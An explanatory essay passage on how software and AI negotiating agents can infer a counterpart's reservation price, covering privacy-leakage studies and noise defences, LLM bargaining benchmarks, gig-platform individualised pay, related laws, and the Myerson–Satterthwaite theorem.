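National authorities enforce the ban and have been able to fine offenders since August 2025, six months after it took effect. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. Budapest Bank's fine under the GDPR, the highest the Hungarian regulator had imposed until then, was less than 2 per cent of €35 million.

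The 2026 changes give some cases to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it now supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or group of companies, developed both the model and the system. If an AI company sold its own chatbot as a tool for reading employees' moods from video, the AI Office would deal with the seller, while national authorities would still deal with other companies that used it. National authorities also continue to supervise police and border systems.

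Regulators have to learn that a system exists before they can enforce the ban. An applicant in a video interview cannot see whether software is scoring her face, and an employer that breaks the ban has little reason to tell her. The Hungarian authority discovered Budapest Bank's software only because it was looking into something else. Its investigation covered more than three years of calls.

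## Estimating the other side's limit in a negotiation

Budapest Bank used its software to find angry customers. A company could use the same recordings to estimate the smallest refund each caller would accept, which would be more valuable to know. Economists call this a reservation price, the worst terms a negotiator would accept rather than walk away.

Suppose a seller would accept 60 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay 100. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they have 40 to divide, and a price of 80 gives each of them 20. If the buyer's software estimates the seller's limit correctly, the buyer can offer 62, refuse to go higher and keep 38 of the 40. The seller still gains 2 by accepting. But if the software guesses 50 and the buyer holds firm at 52, the seller refuses and neither gains anything.

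Guessing 5 too high costs the buyer only 5, while guessing 5 too low can cost the whole gain. A careful buyer therefore offers slightly more than the estimate. For a single final offer, the best price *p* is the one that maximises

expected gain = (100 − *p*) × chance that the seller's limit is *p* or lower

If the software can only place the limit between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, the best offer is 50, which this seller refuses. If it can narrow the range to 55–65, the best offer is 65, which the seller accepts.

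### How a limit leaks out

Each move the other side makes in a negotiation is evidence about its limit. Suppose the software assigns equal probability to limits of 50, 60 and 70, and the seller then refuses an offer of 62. A seller with a limit of 70 would always refuse it. If sellers with a limit of 60 refuse it 80 per cent of the time, hoping for more, and those with a limit of 50 refuse it 40 per cent of the time, Bayes' rule changes the probabilities to about 18 per cent for 50, 36 per cent for 60 and 45 per cent for 70.

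Concessions can reveal more about a negotiator's limit than refusals. If a seller asks for 92, then 76, 68 and 64, each cut is half the previous one, and the price will approach 60 if the pattern continues.

A quick reply may reveal urgency. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites research on more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which more patient buyers got lower prices.

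A negotiator's wording can also leak private information. *MAGPIE* (2025), a privacy test for AI agents that negotiate with each other, counts "This project's success would really help my financial and career trajectory" as a partial leak. When GPT-4 was not explicitly told to keep information private, it partially leaked 48.8 per cent of it and fully leaked 11.0 per cent. Explicit instructions reduced leaks by only about five percentage points in two newer models.

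The other side can also run tests. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, sent personal agents a series of ordinary requests and watched what they chose. If an agent picks vegetarian restaurants and later vegetarian catering, though nobody mentioned diet, its user is probably vegetarian. A supplier could perhaps infer a buyer's budget the same way, by offering the buyer's agent several packages and seeing which it rejects.

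### Inferring an agent's budget from its offers

*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026), a study from Apple, gives the example of Alice, whose AI agent is negotiating a health insurance premium with a budget of $3,000. Cryptography stops the insurer from reading the budget, but the insurer can still see the agent's offers of $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The increases shrink from $250 to $100, and if they keep shrinking at that rate, the offers will level off at about $3,017.

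To measure the leak, Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with limits between $2,000 and $8,000. The agents followed a formula:

offer in round *t* = opening offer + (limit − opening offer) × (*t* ÷ *T*)^α

Here *T* is the maximum number of rounds and α controls how quickly the agent concedes. Rani trained three prediction programs on some of the negotiations and tested them on others. An estimate counted as correct if it was within $300 of the true limit, or 5 per cent of the full range. The programs were right 82 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for always guessing the middle of the range.

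Real agents' limits may be harder to estimate, because the formula's offer equals the limit in the last round, which gave the programs an easy pattern to learn. The programs also saw the whole negotiation, including the final price, so their estimates came too late to use in that negotiation, though they could still help an insurer when Alice renews her policy. On the other hand, a real counterpart could choose its offers to test the limit, while Rani's programs only observed.

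### What hiding the limit costs

Rani's defence adds a random amount to each offer, larger in early rounds than in later ones, but never lets an offer exceed the limit. This reduced the programs' accuracy to between 33 and 40 per cent. Rani calls this a reduction of 43 to 50 per cent, but those figures are percentage points, so the proportional reduction is larger. A program that adapted to the randomness gained only 1.6 points.

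The defence also made negotiations 43 per cent longer. The share that ended in a deal fell from 97.0 to 90.4 per cent, so failures more than tripled. Rani also varied the amount of noise, in separate runs whose results differ slightly:

| Noise setting | Limits inferred correctly | Negotiations that succeeded | Price as a share of the buyer's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 97.0% | 89.0% |
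| 0.05 | 68.5% | 93.2% | 88.9% |
| 0.25 | 41.5% | 91.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.50 | 30.0% | 90.5% | 93.2% |
| 1.00 | 26.5% | 90.5% | 95.4% |

The rise in the last column is bad for a buyer, though Rani treats it as a small benefit. A buyer with a limit of $5,000 would pay about $4,450 without noise and $4,770 with the most noise, so hiding the limit this way would cut the buyer's gain from $550 to $230. This is probably because the other side accepts offers that happen to come out high and rejects those that come out low.

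The paper also proves a guarantee called differential privacy, which means that, apart from a small allowance, no set of offers is more than e^ε times as likely under one limit as under a nearby one. A small ε means strong privacy, but at the paper's settings ε is 20 for the last round alone, which allows a ratio of about 485 million. The proof also assumes that the cap on offers is a public number, but the experiments used the secret limit itself as the cap. The measured fall in accuracy is therefore better evidence for the defence than the proof is.

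### Language models as negotiators

Language models do not yet seem to make good use of such estimates. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 models bargained with a simulated counterpart for up to ten rounds and stated what they believed about its limit, its urgency and how aggressive it was. None of the leading models' beliefs became more accurate overall over the rounds, mainly because the models misjudged how aggressive the counterpart was. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but won only 60 per cent of the available gain, while Claude Opus 4.6 won 69 per cent.

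Zhang and colleagues then gave the models better information. When Claude Opus 4.7 received the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden traits, it closed only 1 per cent of the gap between its results and those of a near-optimal strategy. When told the actual traits, it closed the whole gap. A very precise estimate could therefore help such a model far more than a fairly good one.

Researchers do not seem to have tested whether language models can estimate a human negotiator's limit. People's limits may be harder to estimate than those of some models. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people and language models in a sale where any price between $225,000 and $235,000 suited both sides. People usually settled near the middle, while GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, acting as sellers, revealed their limits early.

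A stronger AI model can get better prices even in friendly trades. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees had Claude agents negotiate trades of their belongings, with $100 each to spend. In some versions of the market, the company randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. People rated the fairness of both models' deals almost identically, and of the 28 people who used each model once, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

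Opus sold one lab-grown ruby for $65 after asking for $60 and attracting several bidders, while Haiku asked for $40 and got $35. A higher opening price could explain much of that difference, so Opus may not have won by inferring the other side's limit.

### Pay set for one worker

A platform that offers a worker hundreds of jobs a month can learn a lot about that worker's reservation price. If a driver regularly accepts £8 for a ten-minute trip and declines £7, the driver's limit for that trip is probably between the two.

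It is disputed whether platforms use such estimates to set an individual's pay. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) quotes Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch, who warned that Uber's new pay algorithm could learn "the lowest rate a driver will take for a ride" but added that there was no evidence Uber was doing this. *Gig Companies Are Using Your Data* (Sheera, 2026) relays a stronger claim from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, that platforms such as Uber and Lyft track how often people find work and what they earn, to identify those who will accept the lowest pay.

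*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines Uber's pay in the UK, using data from 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023, drivers' hourly income before costs fell from over £22 to just over £19, adjusted for inflation (University of Oxford, 2025). This fits the suspicion, but Uber could also have reduced drivers' income by taking a larger share of every fare, without estimating anyone's limit.

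Uber could also let drivers compete for trips. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School wrote that Uber now has to pay only "the minimum any driver will accept for each trip", as quoted in San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*. If Uber shows a trip to several drivers and gives it to the first who accepts, it can fill the trip at a low fare without predicting what that driver would accept. Uber replies that drivers "have full control" and can decide which trips are worth their time. That is true of each trip, but every decision also gives the company information about the driver's limit.

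A good test would be to compare what drivers are offered for the same trip at the same moment, and check whether those who accepted low fares in the past are offered less. Kala (2025) notes that no public dataset combined pay, job details and workers' individual attributes, so he assembled one covering about two million trips by 647 US Uber drivers.

The practice is probably still uncommon outside app-based work. Even the Federation of American Scientists' *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages*, which recommends that states ban it, acknowledges that it may not yet be widespread elsewhere.

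### Laws on individually set pay

No US state appears to have a ban in force. Colorado came closest, with a bill against using surveillance data to set individual wages and prices, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on 2 June 2026. According to Route Fifty's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026), he argued that it was too broad and "would punish differentially lower prices, not just higher prices". EPIC's *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) replies that the bill exempted a long list of discounts. But Polis also objected that the bill covered any technology that "incidentally influences a price or wage amount".

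New York has a narrower proposal, limited to wages. The State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), introduced in February, would prohibit "surveillance wages". On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed four laws on AI and workplace surveillance, one of which restricts AI surveillance that infers emotions. Judging by Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), none of them covers setting pay. The EU Platform Work Directive's list of forbidden inferences does not include the lowest pay a courier would accept.

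Some laws instead limit the evidence available for estimating the other side's limit. Since 1 July 2026, Virginia has barred employers from seeking or relying on an applicant's wage history, which is a good clue to what the applicant would accept. Employers must also put pay information in job advertisements, according to NTD's *States Roll Out New Workplace Laws* (2026). Applicants therefore reveal less about their limits and learn more about the employer's.

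### Why hidden limits destroy good deals

Secrecy can hurt both sides. The seller of the bicycle may claim to need 85 and the buyer may claim to have only 75. If neither gives way, they lose a deal worth 40.

In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can achieve every worthwhile trade if people are free to walk away, have no incentive to lie and receive no money from outside, as Bergemann and colleagues summarise the result. The theorem assumes that each side's limit is private and that neither can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile.

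A mediator can remove both sides' incentive to lie about their limits if a third party subsidizes the trade. Each side tells the mediator its limit, and they trade if the buyer's is higher. The buyer pays the seller's stated limit, 60, so gains nothing by understating what the bicycle is worth. The seller receives the buyer's stated limit, 100, so gains nothing by exaggerating. The third party supplies the missing 40. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no rules that keep both sides honest can avoid a subsidy without losing some trades that would benefit both.

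If both limits are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the best procedure without a subsidy produces a deal only when the buyer's limit is at least 25 above the seller's. It misses 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable ones, so it loses only 16 per cent of the possible gains.

### The case for verified honesty

With a trustworthy test of honesty, the theorem's main assumption, that limits are private, would no longer hold. The buyer and seller could agree in advance to split the difference, state their limits, pass the test and trade at 80. They would also save the time they now spend bluffing. Similar tests could help people keep agreements. A supplier could prove that it intends to deliver, or each side in a ceasefire could prove that it isn't planning an attack, though intentions can change after the test.

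Current technology is far from being able to estimate the other side's limit reliably. Lie detection from text is right only about three-quarters of the time, so it would often judge honest negotiators to be lying. Bluffers would also have a strong incentive to learn how to beat it.

Even a perfect test would help both sides only if both took it and had already agreed how to divide the gain. If only the seller took it, the buyer would offer 62. Making the test voluntary might not protect the seller. Sellers with a limit of 90 would gladly take it to justify a high price. Buyers would then assume that anyone who refused had a lower limit, so sellers with a limit of 80 would want to take it too, and so on down, until refusing revealed almost as much as taking it.

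### When inference enlarges the total

Inferring the other side's limit creates value when it leads to a deal that would otherwise have failed. For example, a buyer who knows nothing about the seller's limit might offer 50 for a bicycle and fail to get it, while a buyer with a good estimate might offer 65 and succeed. If the buyer and seller would have agreed on 80 anyway, an estimate that lowers the price to 62 only moves 18 from the seller to the buyer.

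Both effects can occur together. Suppose 90 out of 100 such negotiations succeed at a price of 80, and that once buyers have the software, 95 succeed at 62:

| | Total gain | Buyers' gain | Sellers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 3,600 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| With the software | 3,800 | 3,610 | 190 |

The total rises by 200, but the sellers lose 1,610. If they respond by adding noise to their offers, as Rani's agents did, some of the extra deals will fail again.

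Software that infers the other side's limit mainly learns how far it can push, while software that infers the other side's priorities can find trades that benefit both. For example, a car buyer may care most about quick delivery and the dealer about price, so both gain if the buyer pays slightly more to get the car this week. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested this with language models negotiating ten terms of a car sale. They scored each side's result from 0, no better than walking away, to 1, its ideal deal. When both sides knew each other's priorities, their combined score rose from 1.096 to 1.148. But when only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer gained and the seller lost, because the seller tended to give the buyer what it wanted without asking for enough in return.

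A ride-hailing platform that learns which drivers prefer short trips near home can match them to suitable passengers, which benefits everyone. Estimating the lowest pay a driver will accept can also create value if it leads the platform to raise an offer the driver would have refused. But if the platform uses the estimate to offer £7 to a driver who would otherwise have received £8, the passenger gets the same ride and the driver loses £1.
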